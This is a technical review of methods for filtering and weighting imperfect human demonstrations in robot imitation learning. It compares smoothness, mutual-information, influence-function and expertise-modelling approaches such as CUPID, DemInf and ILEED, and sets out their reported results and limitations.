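Cowling's results show why it helps to record where an attempt fails. In his demonstrations, the operator waited a median of 2.8 seconds before moving. Diffusion Policy copied the pause and never started in 106 of 110 attempts. After he trimmed the pause and retrained, it failed to start in only 15 of 150. ACT and π0.5 learned from the untrimmed recordings and always started, so a fault in the data that stops one policy may have little effect on another. SmolVLA failed to start in 94 of 200 attempts, which made its overall score look like a problem with handling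 the ball. When trained on 200 demonstrations, it succeeded in 71% of the attempts it started, compared with 38% of all attempts.

Engineers should also set up rare situations on purpose. If the nut lies against a wall in 2% of starting positions, 50 random rollouts have a 36% chance of never including that case. Most operators may also have made the same mistake in these situations, so the recordings of them are worth checking. Success rates can differ a lot even between common positions. Over all amounts of data, π0.5 succeeded in 65% of attempts, but in only 6 of 20 at its worst ball position and 17 of 20 at its best. Picking out the worst position after seeing the results exaggerates the problem, so a fair estimate needs new rollouts there. Ruling out a fault also takes many attempts. If a policy succeeds in all 25 attempts with the nut against the wall, the 95% interval still allows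 a failure rate of up to 13%.

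## Deciding which demonstrations to keep

When a policy copies a fault, the obvious remedy is curation, which means finding the demonstrations that caused it and retraining without them. Curation can matter even for very large datasets. DROID, for example, contains 76,000 demonstrations from 13 institutions. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the developers of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, found that DROID hurt performance and sharply reduced its weight in training.

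Deleting demonstrations can also harm the policy, because a clumsy recording may contain the only example of something the robot needs. Curation methods differ in how much information they use to decide what to keep. The least demanding use only the recorded motion, while the most demanding run a trained policy and trace its successes and failures back to individual demonstrations.

### Smoothness and speed

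Skilled operators tend to move in a few confident strokes, while beginners hesitate and correct themselves. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, try to detect this from the frequency content of the gripper's path. They split the path into slow and fast oscillations with a Fourier transform and add up the power:

W = Σ_Ω Σ_d |X_d(Ω)|²

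Here X_d(Ω) is the strength of the oscillation at frequency Ω in direction d. The method discards the demonstrations with the highest W. Scoring a 300-demonstration dataset takes about ten seconds, compared with five or six hours for two methods that must train models first.

The researchers tested the score on Layman2, a set of demonstrations by 15 non-experts. Removing half of the demonstrations raised a diffusion policy's success rate from 31% to 86% on the can task and from 44% to 79% on the square-nut task. They also asked five older adults to teach a real robot to open a microwave. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on all of a participant's demonstrations gave an average success rate of 15%, and dropping the worst-scoring 40% of the demonstrations raised it to 38%.

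The score W may work because it reflects the length of a recording rather than the smoothness of the movement. By Parseval's theorem, the sum over all frequencies equals T Σₜ |x(t)|², where x(t) is the gripper's position and T is the number of steps. The formula therefore treats fast and slow oscillations alike, and W grows with the recording's length and the gripper's distance from the coordinate origin. Performing the same movement at half speed would roughly quadruple W, unless the code normalises for length in a way the formula omits. Sojib and colleagues did not test for the effect of length by comparing demonstrations of equal length.

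Bassi (2026, *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*) made that comparison on the robomimic recordings for other smoothness scores, including spectral arc length, which measures how jagged the frequency content of the gripper's speed is. Bassi reports each score's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen good demonstration above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

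On the can task, spectral arc length separated the better operators' demonstrations from the worse operators' with an AUROC of 0.952. The number of steps alone scored 0.957, because the worse operators averaged 304 steps and the better ones 143. Among the 40 demonstrations that took 140 to 175 steps, the AUROC for spectral arc length fell to 0.628, while the AUROC for mean jerk, a cruder measure of how abruptly acceleration changes, rose from 0.584 to 0.896. Only seven of those 40 came from the worse operators, but the same reversal appeared on the square-nut task, where the AUROC for spectral arc length fell from 0.898 to 0.480. Removing slow demonstrations may still be useful when the robot has a tight time limit, but step counts are enough to identify them.

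Ranking operators by skill is also different from finding failures. Bassi scored 3,900 machine-generated attempts at the can task. All were 150 steps long, and 18.4% succeeded. Jerk had an AUROC of 0.706 for success, and spectral arc length had 0.454. Trajectory-envelope distance, which measures how far the gripper strays from a smoothed copy of its own path, had 0.376, so it tended to rate failures above successes. In one failure that Bassi examined, the gripper hovered in place while opening and closing, and a smooth curve can follow that path closely. Reaching down to grasp the can takes a large movement that the curve follows less well.

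Bassi then trained policies on the half of the attempts that each score preferred. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attempts kept | Behavioural cloning | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Best spectral arc length | 33.2 | not tested |
| Lowest jerk | 33.2 | 21.2 |
| Shortest path | 31.0 | not tested |
| Lowest trajectory-envelope distance | 24.0 | 9.2 |
| Successful attempts only | 89.2 | 54.4 |

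Selecting by trajectory-envelope distance clearly hurt cloning. Selecting by jerk helped the diffusion policy but not the cloned one, so a filter that works for one kind of policy may not help another. No score worked nearly as well as keeping only the successful demonstrations. However, RINSE, the method that proposed spectral arc length and trajectory-envelope distance for curation, assumes that someone has already removed the failures. Bassi also had to rebuild trajectory-envelope distance from its published description. In addition, people may fail in different ways from the machine.

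### Dropping the object halfway

Some mistakes leave the motion looking smooth. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) planted faults in 40% of the demonstrations for a simple simulated pick-and-place task and tested whether seven scores could detect them. One set of faults was noise, tremor, detours and recordings cut short. In the other, the gripper opened on the way to the goal and dropped the object.

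A score based on unusual action statistics detected the first set of faults with an AUROC of 0.968, but its AUROC fell to 0.543 on the early releases. Smoothness had an AUROC of 0.244 on those releases, so it usually rated the faulty demonstrations higher than the sound ones. Two scores that also used the recorded states did better, with AUROCs of 0.863 and 0.762. The one that reached 0.863 compares each demonstration with its nearest neighbours in the dataset.

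For each score, Bedi trained a policy on 150 demonstrations chosen by that score. When the data included early releases, the policy succeeded 36.0% of the time without filtering and 62.7% with only clean demonstrations. With the nearest-neighbour score, it succeeded 48.0% of the time. The other state-based score reached only 37.3%, although it detected the fault fairly well, and no score based on actions alone clearly improved success.

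Bedi acknowledges choosing the two kinds of fault so that one would show in the action statistics and the other would not. The gripper command is an action, so a score based on when the gripper opened could detect an early release. Bedi added such a score in a follow-up on the LIBERO simulator, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), where 64 of 80 demonstrations contained an early release. The faulty recordings ran for 500 steps and the successful ones for about 325, and five scores separated the two groups perfectly. After Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, those five had AUROCs between 0.440 and 0.761. The gripper-timing score had the highest AUROC, 0.804.

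The policy trained on the demonstrations chosen by the gripper-timing score succeeded only 13.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the policy trained on the choices of a score with an AUROC of 0.638. This comparison is less convincing than the result about length. Each score kept 60 demonstrations, but only 16 were clean, so every selection included at least 44 faulty ones. The score behind the 90.0% policy also relied on clean demonstrations that Bedi had already identified, which a team with an unsorted dataset would not have.

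Bassi's audit and Bedi's two audits are single-author preprints with no sign of peer review. Their experiments are small, but all three conclude that a curation score needs to be tested on recordings of equal length, and that how well it detects bad demonstrations poorly predicts how well a policy trained on the demonstrations it selects will perform.

### Predictable actions

DemInf, the method that Hejna and colleagues introduced, needs the states as well as the motion, but no rollouts. It estimates the mutual information between states and actions:

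I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall, and H(A|S) measures how varied they are once the state is known. Suppose the gripper should be open in half the situations and closed in the other half. If operators always get this right, the mutual information is one bit. If they choose at random, it is zero, because the state does not help to predict the action. It is also zero if they always keep the gripper closed, because the actions do not vary.

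To estimate this from a few hundred demonstrations, DemInf uses two small networks to compress each state and each short sequence of actions into a few numbers. For each recorded pair, it finds the distance to the k-th most similar pair, where both the states and the actions have to be close. It then counts the states, n_s, and the actions, n_a, that lie within that distance when considered separately. The pair's score is

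constant − ψ(n_s + 1) − ψ(n_a + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. If people act alike in similar states, close matches are nearby, the counts are small and the score is high. If they act differently, the search has to reach further and takes in many similar states with other actions.

DemInf averages the scores over each demonstration and removes the demonstrations with the lowest averages. Removing individual low-scoring moments would be a mistake, because the least predictable moments can also be the most important. In the better operators' nut demonstrations, the score was lowest around the grasp, where the exact time the gripper will close is hard to predict.

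When Hejna and colleagues trained image-based cloning policies on the filtered data, success on the can task was more than 10% higher than with all the data. On the square-nut task, DemInf was the only method they tested that improved on the full dataset. They also recorded demonstrations of a real robot putting a pen in a cup, half of them with deliberate mistakes. Training on the half that DemInf kept gave a much better policy than training on a random half. Training on all of the data worked slightly better still; even poor demonstrations can help a network learn to interpret images.

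### Learning from successful and failed rollouts

Unlike these scores, Demo-SCORE, introduced by Annie Chen and colleagues in 2025, is based on what the trained robot does. A policy is first trained on all the demonstrations, and a classifier then learns to tell states in its successful rollouts from states in its failed ones. The classifier estimates the probability of success for every state in a demonstration, and the method keeps the demonstrations with the highest average.

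This works best when the demonstrations that cause failures pass through visibly different states from the others. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), who developed the competing method *CUPID*, built their own version of Demo-SCORE and found it relatively ineffective on mixed-skill robomimic data, where successful and failed rollouts contained similar states. However, they gave it only 100 rollouts in simulation and 25 on a real robot. Demo-SCORE also needs both successful and failed rollouts, so it can't learn from a policy that always fails.

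### How CUPID finds influential demonstrations

CUPID tries to answer a more direct question: would the policy succeed more often if a given demonstration counted for less? Retraining without each demonstration in turn would answer it, but 300 demonstrations would require 300 training runs. Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained policy. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
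2. Run it 25 to 100 times and mark each rollout as a success or a failure.
3. For every action in the rollouts, estimate how much each demonstration encouraged the policy to take it.
4. Add up each demonstration's influence, counting encouragement as positive in successful rollouts and negative in failed ones.
5. Drop the demonstrations with the lowest totals and train again.

For a policy trained with log loss, the score of a demonstration ξ is

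Ψ(ξ) = (1/m) Σᵢ (R(τᵢ)/T) Σ_(s′,a′)∈τᵢ Σ_(s,a)∈ξ g(s′,a′)ᵀ C⁻¹ g(s,a)

There are m rollouts τᵢ, each T steps long, and R is +1 for success and −1 for failure. The pairs (s′,a′) come from the rollout and the pairs (s,a) from the demonstration. The gradient g(s,a) = ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) is the direction to move the policy's parameters to make action a more likely in state s. If the gradients for a demonstrated action and a rollout action point in similar directions, training harder on the demonstrated action also makes the rollout action more likely. The matrix C is the Hessian of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for parameters moving less in directions where the loss curves sharply.

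The formula combines two standard results. First, giving a demonstration slightly more weight shifts the parameters in proportion to C⁻¹ times the demonstration's summed gradients. Second, this shift changes the expected return according to the return's gradient, which can be estimated by averaging R(τ) Σ g(s′,a′) over the rollouts, as in the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE. Multiplying the shift by this gradient gives Ψ.

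Suppose a demonstration's summed influence is +0.3 in one successful rollout and +0.4 in each of two failures. Without the factor of 1/T, its score is (0.3 − 0.4 − 0.4)/3, or about −0.17, so it is a candidate for removal. Even a policy that fails every time provides information, because the demonstrations that contributed to the failing behaviour get the lowest scores.

Agia and colleagues approximate the calculation. They compress each gradient to 4,000 numbers and, because a diffusion policy's log-probabilities are hard to compute, use a substitute based on the size of the noise it predicts. The scores only have to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones, which takes fewer rollouts than estimating each demonstration's effect accurately. The quality of the selected data stabilized after 25 to 50 rollouts on the cube-lifting and square-nut tasks, and after 50 to 100 on Transport, a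 harder two-arm task.

The method scores each demonstration separately, so it does not account for their combined effect. Two near-identical recordings of an important move might each seem dispensable, although removing both would hurt the policy. The method also does not determine how many demonstrations to remove.

### CUPID's results

Agia and colleagues found that the benefit of filtering depended heavily on the task. On Transport, a version that gave equal weight to CUPID's score and a measure of demonstration quality beat the official diffusion policy while using less than a third of the 300 demonstrations. On the cube-lifting task, about 15% of the data was enough. On the square-nut task, removing almost any demonstration lowered success.

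Demonstrations that people rated highly did not always improve the trained policy. DemInf selected demonstrations with better skill labels than CUPID did, but policies trained on CUPID's selections performed as well or better. Removing demonstrations in order of their labels, worst first, lowered success on two of the three tasks.

Two experiments on a real robot show that CUPID can find problems in demonstrations that a skill label would miss. In the first, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations it slid the bin into place, and in 40 it first picked the bin up and put it down in front of the shelf. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but was invisible to the camera. The policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and never succeeded. After CUPID removed many of the sliding demonstrations,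 or chose which new demonstrations to add, the success rate rose to between 84% and 88%.

The second task was to pull a book from a shelf. A book standing alone could come out horizontally, but one with another book on top had to come out vertically. Of the 80 demonstrations with a white background, 60 showed a book standing alone, while all 40 with a dark background showed a stack. The policy learned to pull horizontally whenever the background was white, the same kind of causal confusion as braking when the dashboard light is on. CUPID removed many of the demonstrations of horizontal pulls with a white background, and success rose from 44% to 84%, though each rate comes from only 25 rollouts.

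Data selected with these small diffusion policies also improved π0, a pretrained vision-language-action model, on the bin task and a rope-tying task. Pretraining had not made the model robust to bad demonstrations.

Sojib and colleagues got much worse results with CUPID. In eight comparisons, they removed half of the demonstrations and trained diffusion policies on the rest. Average success was 58% without filtering, 53% with CUPID, 71% with DemInf and 74% with their own frequency score. On the square-nut task with exact object positions, discarding half the data with DemInf or the frequency score did not clearly reduce success, although Agia and colleagues had found nearly every demonstration useful.

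Part of the disagreement may come from the amount of data. Agia and colleagues began filtering from about 200 demonstrations, while Sojib and colleagues began with 270 and so had more to spare. The type of policy may explain why Hejna and colleagues saw an improvement on the same task. They used plain cloning, which poor demonstrations had harmed in Mandlekar and colleagues' experiments. But all three groups were promoting their own method, so an independent comparison would be better evidence than any of their rankings.

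### Comparing with a few good examples

Quality over Quantity, or QoQ, uses influence functions without needing rollouts. In *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026), the engineers supply a small validation set of demonstrations that show what they want. The score for a recorded action is

q(s,a) = max_(s′,a′)∈V ĝ(s′,a′)ᵀ ĝ(s,a)

where V is the validation set and ĝ is the gradient g scaled to length 1. The score is high if training on the recorded action would make at least one validation action more likely. CUPID adds up influence over all the rollout actions, but Lee and colleagues found that sums of this kind gave unstable estimates. An example of picking up an object, for instance, may reveal little about whether a screwing motion is any good, so they use only the closest match. They then average the scores over each demonstration and keep the best ones, because choosing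 individual actions selected too many grasps and too few of the movements between them.

One test used 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at the can task, with ten successful ones as the validation set. Across their experiments, Lee and colleagues report success rates up to 23.2% higher in simulation and 30.0% higher on a real robot than with earlier methods that select data by similarity. When they knew how many attempts had succeeded, they kept exactly that number. A team with unlabelled data would have to guess it. The method scores demonstrations by their effect on validation loss, which predicted success poorly in the robomimic experiments.

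### Useful demonstrations that filters remove

Smoothness scores can penalise slow, careful work. Bassi created three artificial demonstrations: a quick one, the same movement at half speed, and the quick one with a sideways correction before the grasp. The slow one got the worst spectral arc length score, although every part of it was as smooth as the quick one. If a robot is learning to carry a full cup, filtering by this score could remove the best demonstrations to copy.

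The corrected demonstration scored worst on jerk and trajectory-envelope distance, so filtering by these measures may remove the recoveries a robot needs when it drifts off course. Sojib and colleagues accept that beginners' recordings contain useful recoveries, but argue that movements far from the usual path can lead a policy into situations it cannot escape. Both concerns can be valid, but in Agia and colleagues' rope-tying task, filtering out many of the lower-quality demonstrations, which included retries and recoveries, improved the policy.

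DemInf can remove a rare method because fewer people use it or because its movements vary more. In the bin task, it rated the pick-and-place demonstrations as lower quality and removed demonstrations of both methods, so the robot kept sliding the bin. Adding a quality measure to CUPID had helped on Transport but caused the same failure here. DemInf can also wrongly favour demonstrations with long pauses, because an operator's actions are easy to predict during a pause, which raises the score.

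Demo-SCORE can give good demonstrations low scores when they show a situation that the policy handles badly. In the book task, the policy's failures happened when another book lay on top, so the classifier appears to have learned to associate stacks with failure. Demonstrations with a stack then scored poorly, even though they showed the vertical pull that the robot needed to learn.

CUPID's scores depend on which situations come up in its rollouts. If a rare situation, such as the nut lying against a wall, never comes up, CUPID scores demonstrations of it only by their effect on ordinary cases. CUPID could identify sliding as the brittle method because the rollouts used the altered bin. With the original bin, sliding would probably have scored well. QoQ has the same weakness with its validation set, since a set of ten sliding examples would give little reason to keep a pick-and-place demonstration.

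Before deleting the rejected demonstrations, engineers can group them by method, starting position and operator, and check whether the deletion would remove any group entirely. They can also train a policy on a random selection of the same size as the kept set, to test whether selecting by score works better than selecting at random. If the rejected demonstrations include the only examples of a rare situation, it is safer to keep some of them or reduce their weight than to delete them all.

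## Weighting demonstrators and actions by reliability

Deleting a demonstration discards its good moments along with its bad ones. Weighted cloning keeps the recording but lets each action count for more or less. It looks for the policy that minimises

−Σ w(s,a) log π(a|s)

where the sum covers every recorded state-action pair and w(s,a) is the pair's weight. A weight of 1 everywhere gives ordinary behavioural cloning, and a weight of 0 deletes the pair. If q(a|s) is again the fraction of recorded moments in state s at which people took action a, a flexible model with plenty of data ends up at

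π(a|s) = w(s,a) q(a|s) / Σ_b w(s,b) q(b|s)

Suppose 40% of demonstrators take the right action in a state and 60% take the same wrong shortcut. Halving the shortcut's weight raises the right action's share from 40% to 57%. The weights have to differ between actions in the same state, because a weight that depends only on the state scales both actions equally and leaves their shares unchanged.

The ideal weight is the probability that a good policy produced the pair. By Bayes' rule,

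p(s,a) P(good|s,a) = P(good) p_good(s,a)

where p is the distribution of all recorded pairs and p_good is the distribution of the good ones. Training on everything with these weights therefore has the same effect as training on the good pairs alone. Nobody knows P(good|s,a) in practice, and the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### Labels, trusted examples and agreement

One way to estimate the reliability of demonstrated actions is to ask human annotators. In 2019, Yueh-Hua Wu and colleagues used confidence labels to reweight imperfect demonstrations. A label of 0.8 means that the annotator sees an 80% chance that a good policy produced the action. Annotators label only a small part of the data, and a model predicts labels for the rest. Someone still has to watch the recordings, and two annotators may disagree about the same one.

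Discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC), which Haoran Xu and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a small set of trusted demonstrations instead, alongside a larger mixed set. It trains a discriminator D to estimate whether a pair is good. Labelling the whole mixed set as bad would be wrong, because it contains good pairs too. The loss, as set out in *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023), corrects for this:

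η E_T[−log D] + E_M[−log(1 − D)] − η E_T[−log(1 − D)]

E_T and E_M are averages over the trusted and mixed sets, and η is the share of the mixed set that is good. The second term penalises high scores for all pairs in the mixed set, and the third removes the penalty on the good pairs. The loss is lowest at D = η p_T(s,a) / p_M(s,a), which equals P(good|s,a) if the trusted set is typical of good behaviour. With η = 0.5, an action equally common in both sets scores 0.5, and one ten times rarer in the trusted set than in the mixed set scores 0.05.

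DWBC also gives the discriminator the policy's log-probability for the action. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) points out that the discriminator may then no longer estimate the ratio correctly. Its method omits this input and did well on both kinds of mixed data tested, while DWBC did well on only one. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) also reports that DWBC performed poorly in its tests, though both papers propose competing methods.

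A small trusted set causes two further problems. First, *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) notes that the discriminator's boundary tends to become biased when mixed data greatly outnumber trusted data. Second, good actions get low weights in situations that the trusted set never covers. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) argues that this wastes many useful demonstrations, and instead weights actions by whether they improve on the current policy's choice.

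Fumihiro Sasaki and Ryota Yamashina's behavioural cloning from noisy demonstrations (BCND, 2021) needs neither labels nor trusted data. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) describes each round of BCND training as weighting an action by the probability that the previous round's policy gave it. If the first round learns q(a|s), round k learns a policy proportional to q(a|s)ᵏ. For a flexible model, this is the same as sampling from an ordinary cloned policy at a temperature of 1/k. Lowering the temperature makes scattered mistakes rarer, but a mistake that most demonstrators make becomes more common.

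Real networks are less flexible, and BCND also averages several policies. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) compared BCND with plain averaging of five cloned policies on demonstrations with artificial noise. On a task where a robot arm picks up an object, BCND succeeded 52.9% of the time and plain averaging 51.4%, so the weights added very little.

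### Estimating expertise state by state

ILEED, the method introduced in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, uses information that most datasets already contain, namely who recorded what. It assumes that everyone shares one good policy π but follows it only some of the time, and otherwise acts at random. With |A| possible actions, demonstrator i's policy is

πᵢ(a|s) = ρᵢ(s) π(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|

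The expertise ρᵢ(s) lies between 0 and 1 and comes from

ρᵢ(s) = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ)

where f(s) is a list of numbers for how much each skill matters in state s, ωᵢ lists how good demonstrator i is at each skill, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For continuous actions, the model widens the good policy's bell curves as expertise falls.

Training adjusts π, f and every ωᵢ together to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the recordings:

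−Σᵢ Σ_(s,a)∈Dᵢ log[ρᵢ(s) π(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|]

Differentiating this with respect to the policy's parameters shows that ILEED is a form of weighted cloning. Each pair gets the weight

w = ρᵢ(s) π(a|s) / [ρᵢ(s) π(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|]

which is the estimated probability that the demonstrator was following the good policy at that moment.

Suppose Ana is good at grasping and Ben is good at inserting. Each stage has four possible actions, one of them right. In 100 recorded grasping moments each, Ana takes the right action 91 times and each wrong one 3 times, while Ben takes the right action 40 times and each wrong one 20 times. At inserting, their numbers are swapped. Plain cloning pools their demonstrations, so it picks the right action 65.5% of the time at each stage and gets both stages right 43% of the time.

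One can fit the model by hand by alternating between updating the weights and updating the policy and each person's expertise. The fit starts with the pooled policy and an expertise of 0.5 for both people. At grasping, right actions then get a weight of 0.72 and wrong ones 0.32, because the pooled policy makes right actions more likely. Cloning with these weights gives a policy that is right 81% of the time. Each person's new expertise is their average weight, 0.69 for Ana and 0.48 for Ben. A second round raises the policy's accuracy to 88% and Ana's expertise to 0.83, and lowers Ben's to 0.41. The results for inserting are the same with the names swapped. A single score per person could not favour Ana for grasping, because she and Ben are each right in 131 of 200 moments overall and would get the same score.

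The recordings do not determine where this process should end. A perfect policy, with Ana at 0.88 and Ben at 0.20, predicts the recorded fractions exactly, and so does a policy that is right 91% of the time, with Ana at 1 and Ben at about 0.23. Both are much better than the pooled policy. The ILEED paper discusses this ambiguity and proves that the good policy is the only solution under certain conditions, which include knowing f(s) in advance and enough overlap between the skills that different states require.

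The ILEED paper tested specialists using three simulated demonstrators, each expert in one of three grid-world tasks. When they acted almost entirely at random outside their speciality, the best demonstrator scored 0.44 out of 1 and ILEED scored 0.70. When all three were expert at everything, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below the best demonstrator's 0.94. The mistakes were random by design, matching the model's assumption.

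Results on human data are harder to interpret. On robomimic's square-nut task, ILEED averaged 66.4% over seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for the cloned policy with memory. It gained 7 to 8 points when both operators came from the same skill group, 3 to 4 when two groups were mixed, and nothing with all six operators. If the gain came from discounting less skilled people, one would expect it to be larger when skill levels were mixed. The figures for the cloned policy were also taken from Mandlekar and colleagues' published results, so differences in implementation may explain some of the gain. Letting expertise vary by state did not help here, and the reported results use one score per person.

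Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, tested ILEED on demonstrations whose bad actions came from a half-trained policy, which errs in consistent ways rather than at random. When the demonstrators varied widely in skill, ILEED beat plain cloning on two of four simulated robots and did worse on the other two.

### Using one bad policy to find the good one

Pan, Lu and colleagues' own method, LEOS-IL, replaces ILEED's random actions with a second policy that all demonstrators share. A fraction αᵢ of demonstrator i's pairs comes from the good policy and the rest from the bad one:

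pᵢ(s,a) = αᵢ p_good(s,a) + (1 − αᵢ) p_bad(s,a)

If Ana follows the good policy more often than Ben, then pairs that look more like Ana's are more likely to be good. LEOS-IL trains a classifier to predict who produced each pair and converts the predictions into a score for how likely each pair is to be good. It then sets each person's αᵢ to the share of their pairs that score above 0.5, and repeats the process.

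The mathematics works equally well with "good" and "bad" swapped, so an expert checks five pairs, and the method flips all the labels if most of those five are wrong. Checking one pair worked about as well as checking five. The policy then practises in a simulator with the score as its reward, while the method keeps retraining the scorer and updating its list of probably good pairs.

The researchers simulated six demonstrators with 5,000 pairs each. In the harder test, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's pairs came from the good policy. The table shows the average reward for each robot. GAIL, an older method, has the robot practise until a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. The last column shows GAIL's results when it received only the good pairs.

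| Robot | Plain cloning | ILEED | GAIL | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 1,377 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,754 | 3,768 | 3,163 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 28 | 34 | 37 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 437 | 605 | 738 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

Practice made the scorer's "good" labels more reliable. Before practice, only 43% to 79% of the pairs marked as good really were good, compared with 88% to 99.9% afterwards. Plain cloning and ILEED had no practice, so the fairest comparison is with GAIL.

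The test conditions also favoured LEOS-IL. Every demonstrator mixed the same two policies, as the model assumes, and the researchers set the number of pairs to treat as good to match the true proportion, which a real team would not know. *Imitating the Imperfect* states in its conference abstract that the method is guaranteed to recover the optimal policy, but in the full paper this holds only if no other policy can collect more reward by concentrating on a few high-scoring actions.

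### Marking the bad moments inside a demonstration

People often reveal their mistakes by trying again. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses these retries in ReTVL, a method for training a value model V that estimates progress from 0 to 1. Annotators mark when each correction starts, which is easier than deciding exactly when the mistake began. In successful recordings, V's target away from retries is the fraction of the recording that has passed, so frame 50 of 200 has a target of 0.25. Near a retry, V learns from comparisons to score states close to the start of the correction lower than states shortly before and after it.

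The weight of a short stretch of actions depends on r, the change in V over that stretch:

w = clip((r − μ + 2σ) / 4σ, 0, 1)

where μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of r over the dataset, and clip cuts off values outside the range from 0 to 1. An average stretch gets a weight of 0.5, and one with a gain two standard deviations below average gets 0. A missed grasp therefore counts for little, while the correction that follows keeps its weight.

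Qin and colleagues trained each value model on 30 annotated recordings and used it to weight 80 to 200 others. Across four real-robot tasks with 20 attempts each, plain cloning succeeded 41% of the time on average. Weights from an ordinary progress model raised this to 63%, and ReTVL's weights raised it to 80%. ReTVL improved most over plain cloning in stacking blocks and opening a drawer, by 50 percentage points each. On separate recordings with hand-marked mistakes, ReTVL gave bad actions an average weight of 0.11, while the progress model gave them 0.54. The researchers acknowledge that some retries do not follow the assumed pattern, for example when the operator is exploring or the correction also fails.

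Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, argue that a single number leaves out too much, since a low weight does not show what went wrong or which way the arm should have moved. Their method labels every recorded pair with a short text covering the current stage of the task, whether the action is desirable, and how to adjust the movement. A program generates these texts by measuring features such as the distance to the object and whether the gripper is closed, then picking suitable phrases.

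A language model learns to predict the text from the state and action. The policy copies trusted demonstrations as usual, but with an extra penalty if its action makes the trusted action's text less likely:

max(0, CE(policy's action) − CE(trusted action))

CE is the cross-entropy, which is high when the language model assigns the text a low probability. The imperfect demonstrations teach the language model which actions go with which criticisms, rather than supplying actions to copy. Yang, Wu and colleagues report that their method outperforms DWBC and several other methods on eight simulated tasks. However, the quality of the criticism depends on rules that engineers wrote for each task, so the comparison also measures the value of that extra knowledge.

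### Changing the action instead of its weight

Weights can only raise or lower the influence of something a person did. If all the operators hit a puck slightly off-centre, some to the left and some to the right, none of their recorded actions is the right one. Sagheb and Losey therefore extend the loss to actions near the recorded one:

−Σ_(s,a) Σ_a′∈C(s,a) R(s,a′) log π(a′|s)

The set C(s,a) contains the actions within a distance Δ of the recorded action a, and R(s,a′) is the weight of each action a′ in that set. When C contains only the recorded action, different choices of R give plain behavior cloning, DWBC and BCND. Sagheb and Losey treat ILEED as another such case.

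Counter-BC sets R to the policy's own probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1 within C. The loss is low when the policy confidently picks any action within Δ of the recorded one. Suppose two people in nearly the same state move the paddle at speeds of 0.1 and 0.6. With Δ = 0.4, any speed from 0.2 to 0.5 is within Δ of both, and the policy can learn one that also fits neighbouring states.

Twenty people each spent two minutes teaching a real robot arm to play air hockey. The researchers trained policies on 200 to 3,200 recorded pairs (10 to 160 seconds of play), with ten training runs for each amount. Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than plain cloning, BCND and a weighted method based on ILEED. The last comparison is weak evidence against ILEED, because the weighted method did not use demonstrator identities and its weights depended only on the state. Counter-BC took about five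 times as long to train as plain cloning and can perform worse if Δ is too large. It suits tasks with a few continuous controls, where a small numerical change produces a similar movement.

Chen, Yong and Sun repair the recorded demonstrations before training a policy. They look for unusual states and unusual actions separately, and treat the more typical half of each as clean. They then train a diffusion model on the pairs whose state and action both look clean, and use it to reconstruct a suspicious action from its state, or a suspicious state from its action. If both look suspicious, they discard the pair.

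When random noise affected 20% of states and 20% of actions, repair raised success on the picking task from 44.4% to 90.5%. The gains were smaller on other tasks, such as 45.6% to 51.7% for turning a block in a robot hand, where the noise level was 40%. The result depended heavily on how much data the researchers trusted:

| Share treated as clean | 90% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
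| Success on the picking task | 53.8% | 84.6% | 90.5% | 32.6% | 3.0% |

Faulty sensors may produce noise like this, but human mistakes are often different. A demonstrator who opens the gripper halfway to the goal performs an ordinary action in an ordinary state. The filter checks the action and the state separately, so it could easily accept both.

### When most demonstrators share an error

Agreement, predictability and similarity to a trusted set are all proxies for whether an action works, and they can fail. Suppose there are again four possible actions. Two of three operators take the same wrong shortcut 91% of the time, and the third takes the right action 91% of the time. Each operator takes each of the three remaining actions 3% of the time. The table shows what an ideal version of each method would learn from equal amounts of data.

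| Method | Chance of the right action |
|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 32% |
| BCND, second round | 21% |
| ILEED | at most 3% |
| Discriminator, trusting an operator who takes the shortcut | 3% |
| Discriminator, trusting the careful operator | 91% |

ILEED does much worse than plain cloning. Its likelihood is highest when the shared policy takes the shortcut and the careful operator has an expertise of 0, because the model can represent consistent disagreement only as random action. It would also represent someone with a different aim as acting randomly. The discriminator reproduces whichever operator the engineers trusted, including that operator's mistakes. Confidence labels have the same weakness if the annotators also think the shortcut is fine.

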